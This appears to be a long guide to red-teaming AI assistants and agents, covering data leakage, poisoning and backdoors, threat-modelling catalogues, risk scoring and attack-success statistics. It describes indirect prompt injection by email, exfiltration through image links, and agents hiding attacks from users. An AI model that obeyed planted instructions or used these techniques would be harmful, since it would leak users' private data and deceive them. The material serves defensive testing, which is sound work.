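Data that enters a system can also leak out. Kiribuchi and colleagues list six kinds of attack that gather information about training data. In one, membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. This alone can reveal something private, for example if all the records came from patients with one disease. In another, data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training text.

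If a company fine-tunes its assistant on old emails, the assistant might complete a sentence with a customer's real address. Access rights don't apply to what is stored in a model's weights, so anyone who can question the model could obtain whatever it has memorised. Deleting the original email after training doesn't remove the address from the model. Testers who join a project before fine-tuning can add a few invented customers with unique account numbers to the training data and later try to extract those numbers. If they succeed, real account numbers could be extracted too.

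A retrieval store can leak through its search index as well as through the model's answers. The index usually contains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. An attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct some of the text, which is called embedding inversion. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a design that encrypts sensitive embeddings and keeps private content separate from public content. The paper reports no leakage from embedding inversion, membership inference or prompt injection attacks. Many companies protect the original files better than the index, so testers should find out who can copy the index.

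The simplest leak occurs when a search component ignores the reader's access rights, and it requires no attacker. A component that checks those rights can still leak data, because an indexing program cuts files into passages and stores copies, which may lose the files' permissions or keep outdated ones. For example, someone who loses access to a folder on Monday might still get its contents from the assistant on Friday.

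*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a system for fine-grained authorisation of retrieved knowledge as one defence. The check should happen before a passage enters the prompt, because a model may reveal a secret in its prompt even when instructed not to.

Testers can use two accounts to check whether an assistant reveals files to users who aren't allowed to open them. They put an invented project name in a file that only the senior account may open, then ask about the project from the junior account. They also ask indirect questions, such as whether any projects are over budget, since an answer can reveal a file's contents without quoting it. Next they remove the senior account's access to the file and measure how long the assistant keeps answering that account's questions about it. If the system has a shared memory, they should repeat the junior account's questions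 after the senior user has discussed the file with the assistant.

### Questions to ask of each dataset

In step 6 of its method, the Japan AI Safety Institute has testers identify the information they need to protect. This helps them look for leaks, but to find poisoning they also need to know who can write to each dataset. A red team can ask:

- Who can add or change a record, and do they have to log in?
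- Where did the records come from, and did a model write any of them?
- What does the check look for? A filter for spam will probably pass a well-written false statement.
- How soon does a new record take effect, and how would staff remove every copy of it?
- Whose personal or confidential information does the dataset contain, and do access rights and deletions apply to the copies?

Knowing how data enters a system helps testers design tests. For example, if contractors can edit the help pages that the assistant searches, testers can use a contractor's account to add a harmless false statement. They then record whether anyone reviews the change, when the assistant first repeats the statement, and how long it keeps doing so after they delete the page.

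The supplier of a rented model may refuse to answer most of these questions. The company can still ask whether the supplier trains on its customers' messages and get the answer written into the contract. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary may reveal the broad sources a provider used, but it can't show whether someone poisoned a particular page.

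Testers can also look for the effects of poisoning. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and also used other models to question them. These audits sometimes detected the attack, but they did worse when a password activated the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues used a file path as a trigger, which suggests a more specific test for an agent. Testers can run the agent on a copy of the company's real folder structure, with outside connections blocked, and record every command it tries to issue. They need several runs because a backdoor may not work every time. This test could expose a backdoor triggered by names the company uses, but not one with a random trigger.

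Nobody can guarantee clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does by isolating it, limiting its permissions and requiring approval for high-risk commands. Testers can check those controls by replacing the model with a stub.

Leakage from a rented model is harder to rule out. Testers can switch off retrieval and memory, then ask the model about employees who have agreed to take part. If it gives a correct home address that the employee has never made public, the supplier should explain how the model produced it.

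## Turning the map into attack scenarios

The map of the email assistant shows a route from a stranger's message to an outgoing reply, but not who would use that route or whether testers should try it before the dozens of others a large agent can have. To work this out, testers describe the people who might cause a failure and look up attacks on the components those people can reach. They then check the map for whatever each attack needs. If everything is there, they have a suspected vulnerability, which they rank against the others and write up as a scenario.

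### Who might cause the failure

A threat model describes who might attack, with what access and skill, and why. CSET uses a wider definition that also covers people who mean no harm, and compares two examples from real exercises. In one, attackers who know something about a company's assistant hide instructions that make it send them private data. In the other, people without legal training act on a chatbot's false legal advice and may be fined by a court. The assistant should ignore the hidden instructions and perhaps report the sender, while the chatbot should refuse to give advice and suggest a reputable source. A test designed for one failure would reveal very little about the other.

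CSET compares the choice to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone talking their way in gives them personnel files. Lockpicks could even spoil the second test by making the staff suspicious. Testing software also suits only some threats. Garak, a program from NVIDIA, centres on prompt injection, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that an assistant won't delete files while doing what an honest user asked.

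The email assistant needs several threat models. A stranger who knows an employee's address has almost no access but can send any number of messages. A departing employee has a login and knows which files are valuable, but may have no technical skill. An ordinary user who just wants to get through the morning's mail could approve a reply that contains a confidential figure.

Testers can see from the map what each person can access, but they have to guess at that person's skill and motives. Access is therefore the safest basis for ruling out an attack.

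### Microsoft's template

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every vulnerability with the same set of parts, which they call an ontology. The table applies it to one of their examples, an assistant that summarises email, and gives the tactic and procedure in more detail than the original.

| Part | Meaning | Email example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's mail |
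| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who knows the user's address |
| Tactic | A stage of the attack | Get instructions to the model without an account |
| Technique | The method used at that stage | Indirect prompt injection, hidden in an email |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Send the email, request a summary, check it for the scammer's link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model does not reliably separate the developer's instructions from the email's text |
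| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks, and the scammer steals data or installs malware |

When Microsoft's team plans an operation, it fills in the impact first, then works back up the table. Separating weakness from impact also helps developers fix problems, because one attack may exploit several weaknesses. If the email application turns any address in a summary into a working link, that is a second weakness the developer can fix without changing the model.

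The actor can be an ordinary user. Microsoft's team used the same template to test whether an image generator produces gender stereotypes when someone asks for a picture of a secretary and a boss. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. They also point out that most safety research assumes an attacker.

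The template has no separate place for access or skill, so a team should add them to the actor's description. "Scammer" could mean someone who can only send email or someone who has also stolen an employee's password, and the two can reach different parts of the system.

### Catalogues of known attacks

Few testers could remember every attack that might apply to a component, so they use catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI. Both list an attacker's aims at each stage, called tactics, and the techniques used to achieve them. ATLAS also links techniques to documented cases. Each technique has a code, so two teams can tell whether they have found the same thing. Bullwinkel and colleagues use codes from both catalogues whenever they can.

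OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and supply chain weaknesses. It is shorter and easier to use than ATLAS, but Kiribuchi and colleagues note that it gives limited insight into the capabilities an attacker needs. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications still matters for AI products because most of them have a website around the model.

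Kiribuchi and colleagues at the Japan AI Safety Institute drew a diagram of a typical AI system and matched eleven types of attack to its parts. They also gathered from the research literature what each attack requires. The table groups the attacks by what the attacker can reach.

| What the attacker can reach | Attacks | Possible results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's input | Direct prompt injection; evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it); energy-latency attacks (inputs that are very costly to process) | Leaks, broken safety rules, wrong output, wasted computing |
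| The input, with a huge number of queries | Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers); gathering information about training data | A stolen model or leaked data |
| The output only | Prompt stealing (working out the prompt behind a generated image) | A leaked prompt |
| Documents and web pages the system reads | Indirect prompt injection | Leaks or control of the system |
| Training data | Data poisoning | Wrong output, leaked training data |
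| The training program or the model itself | Model poisoning | Leaked data, misleading explanations, wasted computing |
| The distribution of model files | Code injection | Control of the system |
| A fine-tuning service or the model's internals | Adversarial fine-tuning | Broken safety rules, leaked training data |
| The computer's physical memory | Rowhammer (changing stored bits by accessing nearby memory very rapidly) | Wrong output or a stolen model |

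Testers compare these rows with the map. Strangers can put text in the email assistant's mailbox, so indirect prompt injection stays on the list. If the company pays its supplier by the amount of text processed, energy-latency attacks stay too, because a few malicious messages could run up the bill. The model runs on the supplier's computers, where an outsider has no obvious way to reach its memory, so testers can set Rowhammer aside and write down why. They should reconsider it if the company later runs the model on shared machines.

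Kiribuchi and colleagues also provide a reverse table that lists the attacks that could cause each harm. Prompt injection appears under six of the eleven harms, more than any other attack. This helps explain why so many red teams start with prompt injection, though it could also lead them to neglect other attacks.

No catalogue is complete. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their catalogue with ATLAS in 2025, they found no ATLAS entry for prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer. Their own diagram omits ordinary break-ins, because they assume normal security is already in place. It also omits an agent's memory and hand-offs between agents, which are two of the most important things on an agent's map. Catalogues can only list attacks already described, so testers also need to look for routes on the map that match no entry.

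### Dangerous combinations

Some abilities are fairly harmless separately but dangerous together, and a team can find these combinations on the map before it attacks anything. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can read private data, take in content that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction telling the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

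A mailbox supplies two of the three, because it holds private messages and anyone can add to it. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public bug reports that anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot among the products in which researchers had recently found this kind of flaw. The makers usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave.

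The third ability, communicating with outsiders, is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can load an image or offer the user a link. An attacker can have the model put stolen text in an image's address, and the application sends that text out when it requests the image. An assistant that only reads and summarises mail may therefore have all three abilities, even if it can't send replies.

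In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, most attempts failed against every model. Willison's earlier claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent therefore goes further than the evidence supports. The trifecta helps identify where theft is possible but is little help in predicting how often an attempt will work. However, an attacker who can send the assistant hundreds of emails needs only one to succeed.

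Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions. Meta's main addition to the trifecta is "change something", so its rule also covers agents that an attacker could use to delete files or place orders, while the trifecta covers only data theft.

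Meta uses an email assistant as an example and suggests three ways for it to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run without access to real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A red team can test each of these. For example, a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, so testers should find out whether the assistant treats the forwarded text as trusted.

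An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon added a correction, pointing out that untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta's diagram had marked that combination as safe. For example, instructions on a web page might cause a research agent to post abuse under its owner's name. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe results of prompt injection and tells developers to keep using other protections.

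The rule's limit to one session is another weak point if the agent has a memory. The agent could read a malicious page on Monday, save a sentence from it, and act on that sentence on Tuesday in a session that seems to have no untrustworthy input. Testers who apply the rule should treat memory as untrustworthy input unless they can show that no outside content gets into it.

A filter that blocks suspicious text doesn't count as protection under either rule. This is reasonable given the results Willison describes. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports attacks that got past 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

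### Seven scenarios for the staff chatbot

The rules pick out a few urgent combinations, but a team still has to decide how to divide its time among many risks. The worksheet that the Japan AI Safety Institute published from its trial on the staff chatbot shows how one team did this.

Different people filled in different columns. The attack planner started with the system diagram and OWASP's list, identified the places of concern, and described the attacks and risks at each one. Data scientists and information systems and security staff judged how feasible each attack was, what it required and how badly it would affect the system. The system's managers, business experts and the risk department added the business damage and the people who might attack or be harmed. The group then discussed the results, and the team's leader was responsible for the overall rating and the decision to test.

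This division makes sense because an attack specialist may not know what leaking a document would cost the company, and a business manager may not know how hard the document is to obtain. It also keeps the people who built the chatbot from deciding alone that nobody could attack it.

The institute suggests rating each attack's feasibility and impact from 1 to 3. An attack gets 3 for feasibility if it needs no special knowledge and works with common tools and known methods. It gets 2 if the attacker needs basic technical knowledge or has to adapt a method or build a tool. It gets 1 if it takes advanced expertise, a new method or special privileges. For impact, 3 means something like a complete shutdown or a direct leak of confidential information, 2 means a partial leak or a temporary loss of some functions, and 1 means a minor fault.

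Testers add the two numbers. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low. The institute offers this formula as an example and lets organisations use their own method. The table shows the team's final ratings, with totals from the formula.

| Risk scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Total | Team's overall rating | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-1: A malicious prompt gets round the chatbot's rules and leaks secrets | High | High | 6 | High | Test |
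| R-2: Someone puts false data in the document database, and the chatbot repeats it | High | Medium | 5 | High | Test |
| R-3: An attacker overloads the chatbot until it slows or stops | High | Medium to high | 5–6 | High | Test |
| R-4: Improper input makes the chatbot produce harmful answers | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium to high | Test |
| R-5: Chatbot and document permissions don't match, so staff see files they may not open | High | Low | 4 | Medium to low | Put off |
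| R-6: An administrator uploads a document that users should not see | High | High | 6 | High | Test |
| R-7: Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium | Test |

The scenarios follow the map closely. Three of them (R-2, R-5 and R-6) start at the document database, and the other four start at the model's input or output. R-6 requires only a careless administrator, not an attacker. For R-2, the team imagined employees who are allowed to register documents and managers who abuse their power to approve them. For R-3, the attackers it imagined included people who want to run up the company's bill.

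None of the seven scenarios covers where the model or its software came from, even though OWASP's list includes supply chain weaknesses. A company that used this worksheet as its template could easily forget to test for them.

### Why the team put off one scenario

The team first rated R-5 medium to high for feasibility and high overall. It then lowered the feasibility rating to low, "because access rights are not managed in this environment", and the overall rating to medium to low. Its stated rule was to test every scenario rated medium or above.

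R-5 still rates as medium under the institute's formula, which adds its 3 for impact and 1 for feasibility to get 4. The team tested two other scenarios with the same total, R-4 and R-7, so the formula doesn't explain the decision about R-5. The team may have had multiplication in mind, since the worksheet's heading for the overall rating puts a multiplication sign between impact and feasibility. Multiplying gives R-5 a score of 3, while R-4 and R-7 each score 4.

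The decision itself was reasonable because there were no permissions to bypass. The team also tested for the same harm, an employee reading a forbidden file, in R-6.

The "low" label is misleading because it normally means that an attack is difficult. Here an employee may not need an attack at all, since every document in the database is open to anyone who uses the chatbot. A better entry would be "Not applicable until the company adds permissions." With that entry, the team would also be more likely to return to R-5 once permissions exist, when mistakes in them could begin to leak files.

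### How far to trust the score

The feasibility rating depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and AI has made skill easier to obtain. An attack drops from 3 to 2, the medium level, if it needs a new tool or a change to a known method. A coding agent can now build many such tools on request, so the medium level is probably the most out of date.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's main guide recommends using AI agents that write attack inputs automatically once testers give them a goal and a strategy. The institute warns that using these agents takes some skill, but attackers can use them too.

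AI can supply an attacker with knowledge and code, but it can't by itself give an outsider an employee's right to upload documents. R-2 got a medium rating partly because it requires technical expertise and partly because it requires access to the process for updating the database. Only the expertise has become much easier to obtain. Teams would do better to score the knowledge an attack requires separately from the access it requires, and to update the knowledge score before every round of tests.

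Feasibility is also different from likelihood. R-6 gets the top rating because an administrator can upload the wrong file without any skill, but the company can't tell from the rating whether this will happen every week or once in ten years. For accidents, records of misfiled documents would be better evidence than a scale designed to rate attacks.

The addition has a mathematical problem as well. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are ranks, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them. Adding them assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth the same as a step from 2 to 3, and that a step in feasibility is worth a step in impact. Suppose that the three feasibility levels stand for a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of a successful attack each year, and the three impact levels for losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $10 million. These invented figures give the following expected losses:

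| Impact | Feasibility | Total score | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | $50,000 |

Three risks with the same score differ in cost by a factor of 20, and the risk with the highest score costs half as much as one with a lower score. Multiplying the ranks doesn't solve this, because it would give the most expensive risk in the table a 3, the joint lowest score. With real figures the distortion could be larger or smaller, but a team with only the ranks can't tell which.

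The worksheet also allows the team to calculate a scenario's impact by counting each of the chatbot's required safety levels as 3, 2 or 1 and adding the levels for every aspect the scenario affects. A scenario that affects two medium aspects then scores 4, while one that affects a single high aspect scores 3. A team could therefore raise a scenario's score just by describing it more broadly, so that it includes more aspects.

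These faults probably had little effect on the Japanese exercise, because the threshold for testing was so low. Of the nine possible combinations of impact and feasibility, eight are rated medium or high, so a team that tests everything rated medium or above drops a scenario only when impact and feasibility are both low. The scores would matter much more to a company that had forty scenarios and time to test only ten.

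In that case, the team could use the ranks to start the discussion and then compare the scenarios near the cut-off directly. It could also set aside time for any scenario with the highest impact unless something on the map blocks it. A rough estimate in money or hours of lost work, with a wide range, would show the uncertainty better than a single digit, but many teams won't have the data to make one.

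### From risk scenario to attack scenario

The team has to turn a risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios before anyone can test it. The Japan AI Safety Institute breaks the attack into three questions, in the order the system processes data. For R-2, the scenario about false data in the staff chatbot's documents, the attacker could be an employee who is allowed to register documents, and the entry point could be the normal upload page. The team would work on a staging copy so that it doesn't mislead real staff.

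1. **Can the input get in?** Testers upload a document with a harmless false statement, such as the wrong telephone extension for the security desk. They check whether an approver or a filter stops it and whether it enters the search index. They then repeat the upload with a manager's account, because the team's list of attackers includes managers who abuse their approval rights.
2. **Will the model produce the harmful output?** From another employee's account, testers ask for the extension in several different ways, with the correct document still in the database. They record which number the chatbot gives and whether it mentions the conflict.
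3. **Does the output take effect?** Testers check whether the answer gets past any output filter and how it appears on the employee's screen. A link to the source document might help a careful reader notice the mistake. If other software uses the answer, testers have to follow it there too.

The first question doesn't always involve an attack. In the institute's privacy example, testers first check whether the database contains more confidential information about staff than it needs to. They then pose as a member of staff and try to get the chatbot to reveal some of that information. Finally, they check whether the answer gets past the output filter.

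The third question takes the most work when software acts on what the model writes. In another of the institute's examples, the model generates commands for the operating system. Testers first find out whether a malicious prompt can reach the model, then whether the model writes a command that the developer did not expect. After that, they check whether the system runs the command and investigate the damage. A team that stopped after the model wrote a dangerous command would not know whether the system would run it.

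Answering the questions separately is useful even if the attack fails early. If a filter blocks the false document, testers learn that the filter stopped this version, but nothing about the model. They can place the document directly in the staging database and continue with the second question. If the chatbot repeats the false number every time, the company is relying entirely on the filter, and anyone who gets past it will succeed.

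The reason an attack fails also matters. If the employee's account has no permission to upload, the attack stops at that step until the permission changes. But if the model refuses to repeat the statement, a different wording might work an hour later.

One risk scenario can produce several attack scenarios. Another attack scenario for R-2 might start with an outside supplier whose documents the company imports automatically, if the map shows such a route. The institute advises planners to consider how to break through each defence on the map, and to draw on reported attacks, real incidents and protections that developers often forget.

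The team then chooses among the attack scenarios according to its time and budget, and checks each one for ethical, legal and social problems. If the team does not run a high-risk scenario because of these problems, the institute still wants it included in the final documents so managers can see that the risk remains untested.

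## Running the tests and judging the results

The Japan AI Safety Institute splits step 8 of its method into three parts, which move from testing the model alone to testing the whole system. It considers running attack scenarios one at a time, with new prompts for each, inefficient because scenarios overlap. For example, testers first have to get the model to disregard its system prompt whether they want the staff chatbot to give harmful advice or to write a command that damages a server, and the same wording may work for both.

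### From stock prompts to the whole system

In step 8-1, testers send the model a broad range of known attacks without using the scenarios. They can't try every variation, so they sample each family of attacks or have a program work through a stored collection. They want to find out which kinds work on this model, for instance whether it ignores its rules when asked to play a character who has none. If the tools don't support a method, such as building up a request over several messages, testers can try it by hand.

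In step 8-2, testers adapt the successful techniques to their scenarios, working backwards from the component that receives the model's output. Suppose the email assistant's mail tool acts only when the model supplies a recipient and a message in a set format. Testers find out the format, decide what the model would have to write, and look for an incoming email that would make the model write it. This takes knowledge of ordinary computer security as well as of language models. Testers write up the inputs, settings and order of actions as a procedure that someone else could repeat, including any step that isn't a prompt, such as planting a document in the database.

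In step 8-3, testers run the procedure on the whole system and check whether the model's output causes harm once other software acts on it. They reword their inputs in response to the results and pursue new weaknesses they notice. The institute recommends sending the same input several times, because a model's output varies and an attack may work on the fourth try after failing three times.

Results from the bare model help testers decide what to try first, but a failure there is a poor reason to drop a technique. The product's system prompt, retrieved documents and tools change what the model reads, so an attack that fails on the model alone could work in the product. Testers can keep a few of the failed attacks for step 8-3.

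When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, it also started with the model, but without a standard list. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the testers explored raw GPT-4 to find as many kinds of failure as possible, and they interviewed national security specialists who had tried it. In later weekly rounds on the product, the team chose which features and risks to prioritize, recorded its findings, and worked with colleagues who measured and reduced the risks. Some of the team's examples became the starting material for much larger measurements.

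Open exploration made sense in late 2022, when few people had experience with such a model. For a familiar kind of model, running a stored collection of attacks is much quicker, but it mainly shows whether old attacks still work. Microsoft's second team found new risks, which is a good reason to leave some time unplanned in every round.

### Attacker, target and judge

The simplest automated test is a list of prompts and a rule for marking the answers. NVIDIA's free scanner, garak, works this way. It sends groups of prompts, called probes, and runs detectors on the answers. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends it to developers who want to test a model on hardware they already own. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building tests that can rewrite or encode prompts, carry on long conversations with the target and score the answers.

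More flexible tests use one model to attack and another to judge:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, perhaps with a description of the system, and writes an input.
2. The target, which can be a model or a whole product, answers or takes an action.
3. The judge model compares the result with a written rule for success and gives a verdict or a score.
4. The attacker model receives the result and revises its input, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on tries.

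Google DeepMind tried an early form of this on a chatbot version of its Gopher model. One model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and a third model scored the answers for harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the various methods produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, far more than people could have written.

The measured attack success rate depends on the judge. A false positive is a failed attack that the judge marks as a success, for example when the model agrees to help but writes nothing useful. A false negative is a successful attack that the judge misses, perhaps because the answer opens with a refusal but then gives the information.

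When attacks rarely work, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures. It would report 90 real successes and 198 false ones. The team would measure a success rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and more than two thirds of its findings would be wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans include many false positives, and wants experts to check by hand whether each apparent success is real and useful for the scenario.

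A judge is more reliable when it can check an action. In the public competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action the attacker wanted. For most scenarios, a model also scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user, and an attack had to score above 7 on each to count as successful. The organisers based that threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, and another reasonable threshold would have given different success rates.

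Rechecking verdicts helps, but the errors it catches depend on which verdicts are rechecked. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against two Anthropic models, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. This can remove false positives, but it can't recover a success that the original judge missed. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, an AI system judged first and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had an incentive to appeal when the system missed a success, but not when it wrongly credited them with one. A red team can check for both kinds of error by having people label random samples of both the successes and the failures.

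### Where people are still needed

The Japan AI Safety Institute treats automated scans as preparation for manual testing because stored attacks aren't tailored to the system being tested. It recommends using AI agents to supplement experts, and says they sometimes find attack routes experts would not have considered. Agents have become much more capable since the institute gave this advice in March 2025, so they can probably do more of the adaptation in step 8-2 than it assumed.

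People are harder to replace when only a specialist can judge the answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023 because one alarming sentence does not show that a model could help someone cause harm. To be useful for that, the information has to be accurate and detailed across many steps. Local knowledge matters too. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that brings in universities and regional experts.

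The public competition also gives some evidence of what inventive people can add. Dziemian and colleagues found that one template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes. All the attacks that used it came from one participant. This doesn't prove that an attacker model would have missed the template, but a company that hires three testers could easily end up with none who would think of it.

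### One try, 25 tries and 50 failures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated rule for counting success. Suppose that a planted email has to pass three stages, matching the three questions in an attack scenario. It gets past the mail filter half the time. When it does, the model writes the attacker's reply 40% of the time. When the model writes the reply, the mail tool sends it 30% of the time. The chance that one email succeeds is:

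0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

A single email has a 94% chance of failing. If the attacker sends 25 emails and each try is independent of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.94^25, or about 21%. The attacker therefore has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, so a tester learns very little from seeing one email fail.

An attack that fails 50 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 6%. At that rate, a team would see 50 straight failures about 4.5% of the time, or once in 22 exercises. As a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of straight failures is roughly the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 6% after 50 failures and 1% after 300.

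Testing the stages separately takes fewer tries. If testers put the planted email straight into the prompt, they can expect about 20 successes in 50 tries at the second stage, compared with three in 50 for the whole chain. But they should use emails that have already passed the filter. Cautious wording may get past the filter more often but persuade the model less, in which case multiplying the three stages' rates wouldn't give the correct rate for the whole chain.

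The 79% is also correct only if the attempts are independent, and there are several common reasons they may not be. A filter that blocks one exact message will block it every time. An attacker who reads the replies can improve the next try, and a company that notices the attack may block the sender. The success rate may also differ between emails. If 6% of emails always work and the rest never do, a randomly chosen email has a 6% chance of working whether it is sent once or 25 times.

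The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some attacks or tasks apparently kept failing despite repeated attempts. Testers therefore need to measure the success rate over repeated attempts, because calculating it from the single-attempt rate can badly overstate the risk.

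### What tests have measured

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out an attacker's task. The agent tested used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office, travel, chat and banking systems. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on other office tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three systems.

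If CAISI had stopped at 11%, the model would have looked fairly resistant. The jump strongly supports adapting attacks to the target, although it comes from only one, now old, model.

CAISI also examined five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt per task and 80% with 25 attempts. Success varied widely between tasks, and some must have stayed difficult, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have brought the average close to 100%. CAISI advises reporting each task separately, since a low success rate for stealing files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

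Gray Swan's competition in March and April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 of those attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The paper gives a higher average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, which could presumably contain several attempts each. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

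The organisers then selected some of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. These figures show what an attacker with a good collection of attacks can do, but they are a poor guide to how often a typical attempt works.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate against every model, with little sign that attackers were running out of ideas. CAISI says in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that such contests are valuable because people keep adapting their attacks, as real adversaries do.

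Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says that the competition is followed by a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agents. Testing production agents should show more accurately how finished products perform, because attackers also face the defences added by the products' makers.

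The attack success rates that developers report have fallen a long way. Attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026). For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero in 129 is a very good result, but by the usual rule of thumb, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

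### Why these rates can't be ranked

It would be tempting to line up these results and conclude that agents went from 81% to zero in under two years. Models have certainly improved, but the rates count different things:

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, best new attack | Runs in which the agent completed the attacker's task | 81% |
| CAISI, five tasks | Tasks completed within 1 and within 25 attempts | 57% and 80% |
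| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | User sessions in which an agent broke its rules | 12.7% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts, with success usually requiring concealment | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 browser agent | Attempts without and with safeguards | 31.5% and 0.5% |
| The Decoder, Opus 5 | Success within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test | 2.0% |

How a test defines success can change the measured success rate by a factor of two or more. Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the scoring of the final answer, so its success rate was 8.5%. For an attacker who wants to steal a file and doesn't care whether the victim notices, 16% is the better estimate. Opus 4.5 hid the attack in fewer than a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action.

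The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Contestants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it only if it seemed promising. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Attack success rates can be based on different definitions of success, even within one paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated attacks succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task, but human contestants faced a harder test because the agent also had to complete the user's task.

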